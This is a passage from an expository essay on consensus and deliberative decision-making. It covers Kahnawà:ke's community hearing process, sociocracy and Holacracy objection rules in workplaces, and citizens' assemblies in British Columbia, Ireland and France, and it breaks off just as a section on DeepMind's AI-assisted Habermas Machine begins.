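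The commission dropped that rule three months later. Under the Kahnawà:ke Legislative Commission's *Revised Modification to Community Decision Making & Review Process (CDMRP) Hearing* (2024), the commission decides whether the draft is acceptable or needs more work, and publishes its reasons. This is an improvement, but it gives a good deal of power to a body whose members mostly come from the council's departments, with one community representative.

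The Kahnawà:ke Legislative Commission's *2023 CDMRP Survey Summary* (2024), based on 480 responses, found the same two complaints as earlier surveys, that the process takes too long and that few people attend. The commission replies that participation is high even when attendance is low, because residents also contribute through surveys, information stands and written comments. A 2020 survey on cannabis regulations, which 370 people answered, partly supports this. But nobody commented on the draft regulations for the Residency Law during the thirty days allowed that same year, according to the commission's *Kahnawà:ke Residency Law*. Surveys also don't let residents hear and answer their neighbours' reasons, which is the purpose of a hearing.

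Horn-Miller attributes low turnout partly to mistrust of the council and partly to workload. Residents have jobs and families, the staff who guide laws through the process handle several at once, and the drafters have other full-time duties. She asks whether the process fits today's society and how it could be made to fit.

### Can a faction stack a meeting?

In the past, factions in Kahnawà:ke sometimes "stacked" band meetings, bringing enough supporters to get the result they wanted. Horn-Miller says the three-group design prevents this. Suppose thirty people come to a hearing and eighteen of them belong to one faction. The faction would win a majority vote, but in the three-group process it also needs the consent of the other twelve, whichever groups they sit in.

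Her claim is therefore largely right about a faction that wants to force through a law despite other participants' objections. But most of the protection comes from the consensus rule, which would work the same way if all thirty people sat together. Dividing them adds a third group that took no part in the other two groups' bargaining and can judge the result with some detachment.

A faction can stop a law much more easily, because it needs to hold out in only one group. In April 2014 a hearing considered cutting the number of chiefs from twelve to nine. One group quickly agreed to the cut, but the other decided to keep twelve (Mohawk Council of Kahnawà:ke, *No consensus reached on future number of Council Chiefs*, 2014). In an informal poll the council held afterwards, 88 of the 169 participants wanted nine chiefs, 28 wanted ten and 50 wanted twelve (Mohawk Council of Kahnawà:ke, *Election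 Law survey results in; date set for next CDMP hearing*, 2014). The poll may not have represented the whole community, but more than two thirds of those who answered wanted a smaller council. There were still twelve chiefs in June 2026, when a resident again proposed nine. Nothing suggests that anyone stacked the 2014 hearing, but one group of perhaps a dozen people was enough to prevent agreement.

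The design also does not protect people who stay away. If ten members of a faction register for a hearing and nobody else comes, they meet the minimum and can easily reach consensus. A faction cannot do this in the Grand Council, because clan mothers choose the chiefs. Horn-Miller explains that under the older system, families discussed a matter first and sent their decision on through a leader, so someone who missed the council could still have a say.

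Some residents seem to have tried to restore this practice informally. At a consultation in November 2013, several people said that relatives or other community members had asked them to speak on their behalf. The Kahnawà:ke Legislative Coordinating Commission's *No consensus reached at Election Law Community Consultation* (2013) reports that the organisers agreed to run a survey in response to this and to worries about low attendance.

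Low turnout can eliminate the third group. The hearings of November 2013 and April 2014 used only two groups. Kahnawà:ke Legislative Services' *Final Record of Discussion* (2026), the minutes of the Residency Law hearing that ten people attended, shows no division into groups. The participants went through the law section by section, and the minutes list no objections or abstentions. The safeguard against stacking is thus most likely to be missing when few people attend and a faction could most easily stack the hearing.

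Participedia's *The Kahnawake Community Decision Making Process* (2017) points out that letting people choose whether to take part favours organised groups and those with a personal stake in the outcome. It suggests choosing participants at random or recruiting people who would not normally come. It also says that participants must be on the band list, which excludes non-Mohawk residents. Many people who need permission under the Residency Law to live in Kahnawà:ke therefore have no part in writing that law.

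### Working through a council that people distrust

The council's lawyers can change what residents agreed at a hearing when they turn it into legal text. A legal review changed eleven points in a draft Tobacco Law that residents had approved, according to the Mohawk Council of Kahnawà:ke's *Update on the process for the proposed Kahnawà:ke Tobacco Law* (2025). The council said it would take all eleven back to the community. The organisers scheduled another hearing on the law in June 2026, but postponed it.

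Residents who distrust the council have little reason to attend hearings when the council pays for them and enacts the results. The council asked the Kahnawà:ke Governance Project, which worked at arm's length from it, to find out what people wanted instead. The project's 2024 *Community Engagement Report* found general distrust of the council in its interviews. Only 6% of the 209 people who answered its survey opposed a return to traditional government, though respondents had very different ideas of what that meant. About 57% wanted the council to become an administrative body that takes direction from a traditional one, while 12% wanted to abolish the council and another 12% wanted it to keep governing.

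A return to traditional government could leave some people with less say than they have now. Interviewees worried about residents who have no clan or do not belong to a Longhouse, the centre of traditional political and spiritual life. Today, these residents can speak at a hearing if they are on the registry. The project recommends that the community formally adopt people without a clan, and that residents ratify any new system through either the Longhouse clans or a referendum, whichever they prefer.

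## Sociocracy: decisions by consent in workplaces

Sociocracy tries to give employees a say that managers cannot simply override. A company's owner can usually overrule the staff, much as the elected council in Kahnawà:ke has the last word on laws that residents draft. Sociocracy reached workplaces from the Quakers through a Dutch school, and it differs from Quaker practice mainly in requiring anyone who objects to give a reason connected to the group's work.

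### From a school to an electrical firm

Kees Boeke, a Dutch pacifist, and his wife Beatrice Cadbury, an English Quaker, founded a school in Bilthoven in 1926. They needed one for their own eight children, according to Sociocracy.info's *First Implementation of Sociocracy*. Boeke suggested that the pupils hold a weekly meeting to organise their life together. They objected at first and asked him to make the decisions, but he insisted. The children eventually led these "Talkovers" themselves.

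In *Sociocracy*, Boeke (1945) describes the Talkovers as Quaker procedure adapted for children. Under his three rules, members must consider everyone's interests, the group may act only on a solution everyone can accept, and everyone must then carry it out. He hoped that neighbourhood meetings of about forty families would one day send representatives to ward meetings, and so on up to a World Meeting that would share out raw materials.

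Gerard Endenburg, a former pupil of Boeke's, took over his family's electrical engineering firm in the 1960s. In 1970 he cut it from 160 employees to 100 so that he could test his ideas there, according to Sociocracy.info's *Gerard Endenburg*. Boeke's method relied on goodwill, but a firm's staff come and go, and Endenburg could not wait for them all to trust each other. So he asked only whether anyone had a reasoned objection. Minnaar (2023), in *Highly Egalitarian Organizations*, a post on a consultancy's blog, stresses that this design does not require solidarity.

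Two later variants are in wide use. Brian Robertson, an American software entrepreneur, launched Holacracy in 2007, which has a written constitution and much stricter meeting rules. James Priest and Bernhard Bockelbrink started Sociocracy 3.0 in 2015 as a collection of practices that groups can adopt separately.

### The four rules

The rule of consent covers policy, which includes budgets, working methods and who holds which post. Managers still make everyday decisions within those policies. According to Minnaar, people who miss a meeting count as consenting to its decisions, though they can raise the matter again later. This is less convenient for people who can't attend, such as those on the night shift.

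The second rule divides the organisation into circles. A circle is usually a department, including all its staff. It has an aim and makes its own policy within a defined domain. According to a statement from Endenburg's firm, reproduced in Sociocracy.info's *History and Philosophy*, the firm's department circles elected representatives to a management circle. A top circle above it consisted of directors, delegates from the management circle and outside experts.

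Double linking connects each circle to the next one up through two people, the circle's manager and a representative its members elect. Both are full members of the higher circle, so both can object. If only the manager attended, the higher circle would hear about the lower one only from the person with the most to lose by reporting its problems. Georges Romme, a Dutch management scholar, argued in a 1997 paper that the second link protects information travelling upwards as well as downwards. Syscoi's *Hierarchy, teams, self-organisation, levels of learning, circularity, domination, and accountability* (2019) collects the abstracts of that paper and five others by him.

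The fourth rule covers elections, in which nobody stands as a candidate. Each member nominates someone and explains why, and members may change their nominations after hearing the others. The facilitator then proposes the person with the strongest arguments in their favour, and the circle decides by consent. Holacracy's elections are closer to ordinary voting. In Liip's *Governance Meeting Facilitation Playbook* (2019), facilitators count the nominations and break ties before asking for objections, and the candidate answers last. Open discussion spares people from campaigning, but without a secret ballot, an employee with doubts about a colleague has to voice them in front of that colleague and perhaps their manager.

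### A consent round in a bicycle shop

Suppose eight people work in a bicycle repair shop. The steps below follow HolacracyOne's *Governance Meeting Card* (2024), a guide from the company that sells Holacracy training. Other versions of sociocracy use much the same order.

1. **Proposal.** An assistant proposes opening on Saturday mornings, because customers who work all week cannot collect their bicycles. Two people would be on duty, so everyone would work one Saturday in four.
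2. **Clarifying questions.** Somebody asks whether repairs would continue on Saturdays, and the assistant says yes. Nobody may argue yet.
3. **Reactions.** Everyone except the assistant comments in turn, without discussion. One person would prefer late opening on Thursdays. The assistant may now amend the proposal but does not have to, and leaves it alone.
4. **Objections.** The facilitator asks each person, including the assistant, whether the proposal would cause harm. A mechanic objects that only two of the eight are qualified to check brakes. On some Saturdays neither would be there, and customers might ride away on unsafe bicycles.
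5. **Amendment.** The facilitator asks the mechanic what would remove the problem, then asks the assistant whether the change would still meet the original need. They settle on having one qualified mechanic present every Saturday.
6. **Second round.** The other qualified mechanic now objects. The two of them would each work every second Saturday and take a weekday off in return, so the workshop would be short of a mechanic every week. The group changes the plan again. On Saturdays customers will only collect bicycles that a mechanic has checked by Friday, and any two people can serve them. A third round brings no objections.

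The repeat matters because the first amendment solved one problem but created another. HolacracyOne also forbids colleagues from improving the proposal or seeking consensus before the objection round. This stops confident people from taking over someone else's idea, but it also delays help the proposer might have welcomed.

### Who judges an objection?

Imagine that the shop's receptionist objects too, because he looks after his father on Saturdays. Under HolacracyOne's rules, an objection has to pass all four of these tests:

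| Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The proposal would make the circle worse at its work | The proposal is unnecessary or incomplete |
| Cause | The proposal creates the problem | The problem exists already |
| Prediction | The harm is certain to follow, or could be serious before the circle can adapt | The harm is a guess, and the circle could correct it later |
| Role | The proposal would limit one of the objector's own roles | The objector is trying to help a colleague or the circle in general |

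The receptionist's objection fails the last test because caring for his father is not one of his roles at work. The same test could stop him from raising the brake problem if both mechanics had missed it. An objection that the proposal breaks Holacracy's constitution is automatically valid and doesn't have to pass the tests.

He might do better to say that he would have to resign and the phones would go unanswered. Sociocracy 3.0's *Objections* accepts any argument that reveals a consequence the organisation should avoid, and losing a receptionist could qualify. His situation is the same either way, so his success depends largely on how well he can express a private need as a business concern.

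HolacracyOne's guidance tries to limit the facilitator's discretion. In *A Better Way to Test Objections in Holacracy*, Cowan says that a facilitator should judge whether an argument is "reasoned, not reasonable". The facilitator should start by assuming that the objection is valid, then check that the objector has stated a harm, without deciding whether the harm is real. But Cowan also says that the objection "I don't have time to do that" is likely to fail, because governance defines responsibilities and does not allocate anybody's time. Already overworked employees may find this distinction hard to accept.

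Facilitators also misapply the tests. Cowan thinks they use the prediction test to reject far too many valid objections. In *Raising Valid Objections*, he apologises for putting a question on the card that asked whether objectors knew a harm would occur or were merely anticipating it. He says the question has probably done "more harm than good". The 2024 card still has a reworded version of it.

Other practitioners give the facilitator more authority. Marshall (2024), a French sociocracy trainer, insists in *De quelques malentendus fréquents sur la sociocratie* that sociocracy has no veto. If explanation and a round of reactions show that an objector has only a preference, the facilitator acknowledges it and declares the decision made. He considers a timid facilitator more dangerous than a strong one, because informal power games return when nobody enforces the process. The members have consented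 to the facilitator's appointment and can speak up if the facilitator breaks the rules. This is a real safeguard, but the person most likely to need it is an objector whose objection the facilitator has just ruled out.

Groups can judge objections themselves instead. Under Sociocracy 3.0's *Test arguments qualify as objections*, the facilitator asks whether anybody disputes that an argument qualifies. Anyone who does must give reasons, which others can dispute, until the group reaches an argument that nobody contests. If the members lack the facts, they can add a step to the proposal for finding them out. Infoprisons (2020), a Swiss bulletin, defines a reasonable objection as one that the group recognises as reasonable. An objector therefore depends on colleagues who may already want the proposal to pass. If most of them do, the test can become a majority vote on whether the objection is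 reasonable.

An AI system could apply HolacracyOne's tests to every objection, perhaps more consistently than a tired facilitator. But the tests favour people who can describe their needs as harm to the organisation, so an AI system that applied them would too.

### What the studies found

The best-known research is Romme's. In a 1999 case study of Endenburg's firm, he found that the circles were added to an administrative hierarchy that still played a substantial part in controlling the work. Employees had a say in policy but still had managers. Romme was an outside academic when he wrote the study, but he later co-wrote *Construction Principles and Design Rules in the Case of Circular Design* with Endenburg, so his work as a whole is not fully independent. The firm's own statement that sociocracy increased involvement and job satisfaction is even weaker evidence.

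In *Unanimity Rule and Organizational Decision Making* (2004), Romme also used a computer to simulate groups that decide by unanimity. The groups recovered even from severe shocks as long as the pressure to make decisions stayed below a threshold. Near this point, a small change could make decision-making collapse. Large groups were more likely to cross the threshold, so Romme concluded that a large organisation needs small units within a hierarchy. This supports the use of linked circles, though the result depends on the simulation's assumptions.

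In a more independent Belgian study, *La sociocratie*, Douillé, Vandewattyne and van Daele (2015) interviewed 14 employees of a research centre that had partly adopted the method. The employees thought it had broken down barriers between departments, and some reported personal benefits. They also described difficulties, including a conflict over elitism. One said that people used to a conventional hierarchy felt disoriented.

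Marshall replied that the centre was not sociocratic. It had no double links, and management stayed out of the circles and alone decided whether to accept their projects. He is right about these differences, which Douillé and colleagues acknowledged. But he also attributes any actual veto in a consent decision to poor facilitation and insufficient training. If every failure is attributed to poor application, no failure can count as evidence against the method. Marshall, who trains people in sociocracy, also thinks that introducing it requires qualified outside professionals.

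Marshall co-wrote a more favourable study with the academics Anne Carbonnel and Jacqueline de Bony. *The sociocratic organizational design, a managerial innovation in a french cultural context* (2023) draws on observation of an alternative school and a food store. It reports that people learned to make proposals and formulate objections, and that both organisations benefited. Marshall had helped to create and run the school, which gave him access that an outsider would lack, but also a reason to view the results favourably.

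The most prominent evidence on Holacracy comes from companies that gave it up. Medium, an online publishing platform, did so in 2016. Its head of operations, Andy Doyle, wrote that coordinating large projects across the company had become slow and that the record-keeping was a burden. At Zappos, an online shoe retailer, about 14% of employees left in 2015 after the chief executive offered severance pay to anyone who did not want to work without managers, though some probably left for the money. Zappos later moved away from Holacracy. These cases cannot show how often Holacracy fails, because small firms that keep or drop it get no headlines.

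The evidence is thin, consisting mostly of single cases, employees' impressions and accounts by people who teach the method. None of the studies described here compares similar workplaces with and without consent decisions, so they cannot show whether sociocracy improves decisions or mainly attracts firms that already listen to their staff.

### Owners who keep the final say

Like the Belgian centre's management, the board and management of Railcoop, a French railway co-operative, kept their power. Smart (2022), a Belgian co-operative, describes Railcoop's circles as independent of both but able to make only proposals, which the board or management was free to ignore. Each circle named a rapporteur to pass information to and from the board, a much weaker role than one with the right to object.

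Even a sincere manager may be unable to share power for long. Marshall points out that a manager who starts a circle can take back its authority at any time, or be forced to by a superior, but the circle cannot withdraw its consent to the manager. He proposes writing the circles into the organisation's statutes so that no one person can abolish them. Until then, employees have good reason to be wary of speaking frankly. Habermacher (2025), in *Sociocratie et principes coopératifs à l'aune des systèmes de contrôle*, also warns that people can misuse sociocratic rules and advises against applying them too literally.

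### Too many meetings, and small changes

Participation takes time, and employees may feel unable to refuse it. *Elusive domination and the fate of critique in neo-participative management* (Daudigeos, Edwards and colleagues, 2021) describes a French biscuit maker that removed most of its supervisors' posts and invited workers to help run the company. The company used a different participatory model, so the case is only indirect evidence about sociocracy. One production worker said staff were asked to join every group and became "the bad guys" if they did not. Because of the cost, management had refused to buy a new pump to keep chocolate and vanilla fillings apart, but it was willing to pay for taking people off the line to attend meetings. Workers could criticise the production process but found it harder to say they disliked the new system.

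Sociocracy tries to reduce meeting fatigue mainly by reserving consent for policy decisions and letting managers or individual staff decide the rest. This helps only if the circles don't constantly rewrite their policies.

Consent can also favour the present arrangement. Boeke expected readers to worry that his system would prevent progress. He replied that experience had shown the opposite, because people who trust each other move forward together. His experience came from a school he had founded and from the Quakers, whose long delay over slavery is evidence against his claim.

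Later practitioners of sociocracy look for decisions that are "good enough for now and safe enough to try", and set a date to review them. Sociocracy 3.0 also lets members object to existing policies, so an old rule does not stay in force simply because nobody can agree on a replacement.

This makes experiments easier to approve, but it favours small changes over large ones. The bicycle shop can try Saturday opening for three months and stop if it goes badly, so a speculative worry will not block the trial. The same worry may be a valid objection to selling the shop's building, which cannot be done on a trial basis. That caution is often sensible, but a series of trials can also lead to a result that nobody would have agreed to at the start. The shop might add Saturday afternoons, then Sundays, with each step safe enough to try, even if its staff would have refused a seven-day week outright.

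## Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly usually brings together strangers who study one public question for a few weekends or months, report to a government and disband. Members of a sociocratic circle, by contrast, keep working together, so they can revisit a decision after three months. Chwalisz and colleagues count more than 1,000 assemblies, juries and similar panels worldwide. Most assemblies end their discussions with a majority or supermajority vote.

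### From the lottery to the vote

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked its Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform whether to change how the province elected its legislature. The assembly's final report, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), describes a procedure that many later assemblies have broadly followed.

Sortition, the choice of members by lottery, usually has two stages. Organisers invite a large random sample, then draw members from the people who accept, so that the assembly resembles the population. In British Columbia, staff sent 23,034 letters, and 1,715 people said they were interested. Of these, 964 came to a selection meeting, where staff explained the work and 50 dropped out. Staff then drew one woman and one man for each of the 79 electoral districts. When the draw left Aboriginal people almost unrepresented, the chair persuaded the government to add two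 seats for them. Including the chair, the assembly had 161 members.

The learning phase took six weekends. After each lecture, members split into twelve groups led by graduate students in political science. In an hour, each person in a group of thirteen could speak for more than four minutes, compared with about twenty seconds in a meeting of 160. Members then held fifty public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions.

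In the autumn, the assembly worked out two detailed alternatives to the existing system, under which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins. Under the single transferable vote, voters rank candidates in districts that elect several members. Under the mixed-member system, extra seats bring each party's total closer to its share of the vote. The assembly preferred the single transferable vote by 123 to 31. The next day it rejected the existing system by 142 to 11 and recommended the single transferable vote by 146 to 7. The order of the votes probably made no difference, because the single transferable vote clearly beat both rivals. It would have mattered if the assembly's preferences had formed a cycle.

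Under a unanimity rule, seven members could have blocked the result of eleven months of work. An assembly has a deadline, so it cannot keep postponing a decision as a Quaker meeting can. Some assemblies require more than a simple majority. The citizens' panels of the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, which met in 2021 and 2022, needed 70% support to adopt a recommendation. Goeree and Yariv's experiments suggest that discussion makes outcomes less sensitive to the voting rule, so a majority vote after months of discussion may differ less from consensus than one might expect, although the losing side still cannot withhold its consent until the proposal changes.

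### Who says yes?

Only about one in thirteen people who received a letter in British Columbia responded positively. Figures from the British Columbia Citizens’ Assembly on Electoral Reform show how the youngest adults dropped away at later stages:

| | Aged 18–24 | Aged 56–70 |
|---|---|---|
| Province | 11% | 17% |
| Said yes to the letter | 11% | 23% |
| Came to a selection meeting | 9% | 23% |
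| Became members | 7% | 28% |

Staff had tried to balance ages when inviting people to the meetings, but the final draw balanced only sex and district, so chance could make the ages less balanced again.

Most later assemblies also set quotas for age, education and other characteristics. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for ten places, and half the population are graduates. Filling five places from each group gives each non-graduate a 25% chance of selection and each graduate about 6%. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm by Bailey Flanigan and others that makes volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow.

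Somebody still has to choose the quotas. Ohren and colleagues cite the Global Assembly, a 2021 climate assembly whose selection algorithm excluded people from Pacific island states on grounds of fairness. With 100 seats for the whole world, each seat represented nearly 80 million people, so small countries had almost no chance of getting one. This is fair if every person should have the same chance of selection, but it looks much less fair if people whose islands may become uninhabitable should have a say.

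Quotas also cannot make the non-graduates who volunteer resemble those who decline. Vincent Jacquet, a Belgian political scientist, interviewed 34 people who had turned down invitations to assemblies. Some had no time, some disliked public meetings or doubted their own competence, and others thought politicians would ignore the result. Organisers can make it easier for people to find time by paying members and providing childcare. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, also set quotas for how worried people were about climate change, so that environmentalists would not dominate. This works for attitudes that organisers think to ask about, but an assembly may still lack people who distrust politics altogether.

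### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard for democracies to achieve political equality, mass participation and deliberation together. Each familiar procedure tends to fall short on one of the three.

A referendum invites everyone to vote and counts each vote equally, but one vote among millions is so unlikely to change the result that most people have little reason to study the question. An open meeting lets people deliberate and anyone can come, but those who do are rarely typical, as Kahnawà:ke found with its hearings. A citizens' assembly also allows deliberation and gives everyone a roughly equal chance of being selected, but very few people get to take part.

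A large public cannot easily deliberate together. If a million people each spoke for one minute, the meeting would last nearly two years without a break. Splitting them into groups of thirteen would solve that problem but require about 77,000 facilitators. AI tools might make this cheaper, but they would not persuade busy people to attend.

A government can involve the wider public by holding a referendum after an assembly. However, the voters have not been through the assembly's discussions and may not trust a conclusion they did not help to reach. Oregon has tried to share some of what a small panel learns by having about two dozen randomly selected voters study a ballot measure and printing their findings in the pamphlet the state sends to every household. Researchers found that reading these findings improved voters' knowledge of the measure, but many voters never read them.

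### Five assemblies and their results

| Assembly | Members, excluding the chair | What it decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | 160 | 146–7 for the single transferable vote | 57.7% support in a 2005 referendum that required 60% |
| Ireland on abortion, 2016–17 | 99 | 87% against keeping the constitutional provision as it stood | 66.4% voted for change in 2018 |
| Ireland on gender equality, 2020–21 | 99 | New constitutional wording on family and care | Voters rejected the government's two amendments in 2024 |
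| France on climate, 2019–20 | 150 | 149 proposals | A 2021 law adopted some and weakened others |
| France on the end of life, 2022–23 | 184 | 75.6% for some form of assisted dying | A 2026 law allowed it under conditions |

British Columbia's law made the referendum result binding only if the proposal won at least 60% of all votes and a majority in at least 48 of the 79 districts. According to Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005), the proposal won a majority in 77 districts but fell short of 60%. The governing party had won 77 of the 79 seats in 2001 with about 58% of the vote. Under the 60% rule, a share of the vote that had given one party nearly every seat was too small to change the electoral system.

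The government held a second referendum in 2009, and support dropped to 39.1%. Voters rejected proportional representation again in 2018, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia, and the province still uses the old system. The public did not share the assembly's near-unanimity. The people who sent in submissions had also overwhelmingly favoured change, which suggests that people who volunteer their opinions are a poor guide to how others will vote.

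Ireland's first case looks more like a success. The Eighth Amendment, which voters had added to the constitution in 1983, gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions* reports that 87% of the assembly opposed keeping it unchanged. According to The Journal, a majority of only 57% then chose to let parliament regulate abortion rather than put rules about it in the constitution. Members also recommended allowing abortion for any reason up to twelve weeks. A parliamentary committee took up the twelve-week proposal, voters removed the Eighth Amendment in May 2018, and parliament legislated that year.

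The assembly may not have caused the change, since opinion polls already showed public support for reform. Its main contribution may have been the twelve-week limit, which went further than many politicians had expected.

The next Irish assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community. The government instead proposed that the state should "strive" to support care by family members. It also proposed recognising families founded on "durable relationships" as well as on marriage, without defining such relationships. In March 2024, 73.9% of voters rejected the care amendment and 67.7% rejected the family amendment. Voters never saw the assembly's own wording on care, so the results do not show whether they would have accepted it, although the results are sometimes treated as the public overruling the assembly.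 They do show that holding an assembly first does not guarantee public support.

President Emmanuel Macron set up the French climate convention after the yellow vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its members had to find socially fair ways of cutting France's emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. Macron promised that their proposals would go "without a filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He then rejected three of the 149 proposals, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit, and his government weakened others. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

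The members had some power to reject ideas, and they voted down a proposal from one of their own working groups to cut the working week to 28 hours. But they had no power over what happened after they handed in their report.

France's convention on the end of life had a more conclusive result. CESE, an advisory council that represents unions, employers and other organisations, brought the 184 members together for 27 days. According to CESE (2023), 75.6% of those voting supported some form of assisted dying and 23.2% opposed it. Supporters disagreed about the form. The largest group, 39.9%, wanted patients to choose between taking a lethal substance themselves and having someone else give it to them. Another 28.2% wanted patients to take it themselves except in special cases.

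The convention nevertheless adopted its report by 92%, with 3% against and 5% abstaining. If the same people took part in both votes, at least roughly two thirds of the opponents of assisted dying approved a report that recommended it. They may have approved it because it also set out their reasons, and because everybody agreed on improving palliative care. Their position resembles that of Quakers who accept a minute while disagreeing with the decision. Jean-Noël Jourdan, a member of the convention, later told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that 184 citizens could not agree on a single position on assisted dying.

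Parliament also remained divided. Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026) reports that the lower house passed the law on 15 July by 291 votes to 241, after the Senate had rejected it three times. The Constitutional Council upheld the law a month later with some reservations, according to RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026).

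According to 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026), the new law normally requires patients to take the substance themselves, but a doctor or nurse can administer it to those who are physically unable to do so. Parliament therefore chose the approach that 28.2% of the convention had preferred, rather than the more popular option of free choice. It also limited the right to adults with a serious and incurable illness. The convention had reached no conclusion about minors, and 21.7% of its members had wanted no medical conditions at all.

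CESE's *Fin de vie* (2026) presents the law as the result of a democratic process that included the convention, while stressing that conventions do not replace parliament. Macron had already made the legislation a commitment of his second term, so the convention may have affected its timing and content more than whether it happened.

### Does discussion push people to extremes?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leaned. If most members favour a policy, most of the arguments they hear will favour it too. Members may also shift their position to look good to the others, or become more confident when they find that the others agree with them.

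In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie put residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs into separate small groups to discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Differences of opinion within the groups also shrank.

Defenders of assemblies reply that these groups lacked the mixed membership, balanced information and trained facilitators that should prevent polarisation. Fishkin's deliberative polls have all three. Randomly selected people answer a questionnaire, discuss the issues in moderated groups, question experts, and answer the questionnaire again. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn examined 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 such polls. They found no strong or regular tendency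 for groups to become more extreme and, if anything, a faint tendency towards moderation. Fishkin invented the method, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the sample is large.

In a Finnish experiment, Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund gathered like-minded people to discuss the position of the Swedish language in Finland. Opinions became more extreme when people talked freely, but not when a facilitator enforced rules for discussion. Facilitation therefore seems to matter even in groups without a mix of views.

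Deliberation can also bring opposing sides closer. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters for a long weekend in Texas and compared them with a control group that stayed at home. Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer on many of the most divisive proposals and came to dislike each other less. The comparison with the control group suggests that the event probably caused these changes, but it does not show which part of the event did. Participants in a deliberative poll such as this one answer privately and do not have to agree on a text, so they may feel less pressure to conform than assembly members do.

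A very large majority in an assembly can therefore be hard to interpret. The 146 members in British Columbia may have heard the best arguments and agreed with them. But they had also attended the same lectures and read the same textbook, so their votes were not 146 independent judgements.

### Who does the talking?

Luskin and colleagues also found little sign that groups moved towards the views of their more privileged members. This is reassuring about influence, but members can still differ in how much they contribute. Marlène Gerber and colleagues studied EuroPolis, a deliberative poll with participants from across the European Union, and found that working-class participants were less likely to make contributions that met a high standard of deliberation. Their measure gives credit for well-justified arguments, which may favour people trained to argue that way by their education or job.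 Someone who tells a story about a relative's illness might score poorly but still change minds.

Small tables and go-rounds help quieter members to speak, but women can still be outnumbered at a table when the assembly as a whole is balanced. In the experiment by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, outnumbered women spoke least under majority rule, which most assemblies use. Organisers could reasonably avoid placing one woman at a table of men, though the experiment involved groups of five without a facilitator, and a good facilitator might lessen the effect.

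### How sponsors, experts and staff can shape the result

The sponsor usually chooses the assembly's question. British Columbia limited its assembly to "the manner by which voters' ballots are translated into elected members". Many residents complained at the hearings about how political parties behaved, but the assembly could respond only by recommending a voting system that might weaken the parties. The French climate convention had to start from the government's emissions target, even if its members thought the target was too low.

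One remedy is to let citizens add topics. Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which met from 2012 to 2014 and combined citizens with politicians, could choose further subjects once it had dealt with the government's list. It voted by 85% to strengthen economic, social and cultural rights, but the government never held a referendum on the proposal. Since 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium has gone further by letting a standing council of 24 citizens, rather than politicians, choose the subjects for its assemblies. Politicians must respond to the assemblies' recommendations but can reject them.

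Experts have a different kind of influence, because a slanted course could affect every member at once. Two political scientists designed British Columbia's learning phase, and David Farrell, a specialist in electoral systems, wrote its main textbook and helped to teach one weekend. The assembly's report contains no sign that they pushed members towards a particular system. An advisory committee helped to design the programme, and members later chose speakers who had impressed them at the public hearings as advocates for different systems. The French convention on the end of life (Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie) heard more than sixty people from both sides. Its final report lists them and gives detailed votes, so outsiders can at least check the balance.

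Ohren and colleagues quote the political theorist Nardine Alnemr's broader objection that citizens in such processes "are excluded from creating the conditions for deliberation". Letting members choose some of the speakers meets only part of this objection. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the French climate convention, view experts' influence more favourably. They found that organisers and advisers had contributed a good deal, but that members had remained free to make their own choices. The procedure built agreement inside the convention but won little support outside it.

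Staff may also word the question that members vote on. At its final weekend, the Irish assembly on abortion scheduled time for members to comment on draft ballots and agree amendments (Citizens' Assembly, 2017). The University Times (2017) reports that changes to the wording and structure of the ballot delayed a vote. Letting members amend the ballot resembles the Quaker practice of reading out a minute for correction, and a ballot that members understand is worth a delay. In the French climate convention, a committee of lawyers helped turn proposals into legal language before members voted. This made the proposals more precise, but the government still rewrote them.

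Recruiters can undermine a citizens' assembly by not following the selection rules. In early 2018, Irish officials discovered that a polling company's recruiter had found seven new members through friends and acquaintances instead of approaching people at random. The assembly removed the seven, but they had already voted at the one weekend they attended, which was on how to run referendums. They had taken no part in the abortion votes.

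Finally, governments can pick the recommendations that suit them. The political scientist Dimitri Courant, cited by Ohren and colleagues, uses the term "tamed consultation" for assemblies that merely give symbolic legitimacy to decisions already made. In November 2026, about 150 people on a panel about democracy gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026). The Commission can choose which to act on. Chwalisz and colleagues think assemblies build trust, but Welp (2026), in *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism*, doubts that they can restore it or stop populism. People who see a government ignore an assembly may well end up trusting both less.

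Macron's promise shows that a government's word may do little to protect an assembly. British Columbia's safeguard was stronger because the government had to put the assembly's own recommendation to voters, although it then fell short of the 60% threshold. Under a similar rule, the Irish government could not have weakened the assembly's wording on care before the 2024 vote, though voters might have rejected that wording too.

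## The Habermas Machine: an AI that drafts group statements

In a citizens' assembly, staff may help word the text that members vote on. The Habermas Machine gives this job to AI. Google DeepMind published its results in 2024 and named the system after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher known for his theory of how people can reach understanding through free and reasoned discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, describes experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The system uses Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so the experiments are a better guide to the procedure than to what AI can do now.

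### From private opinions to a group statement

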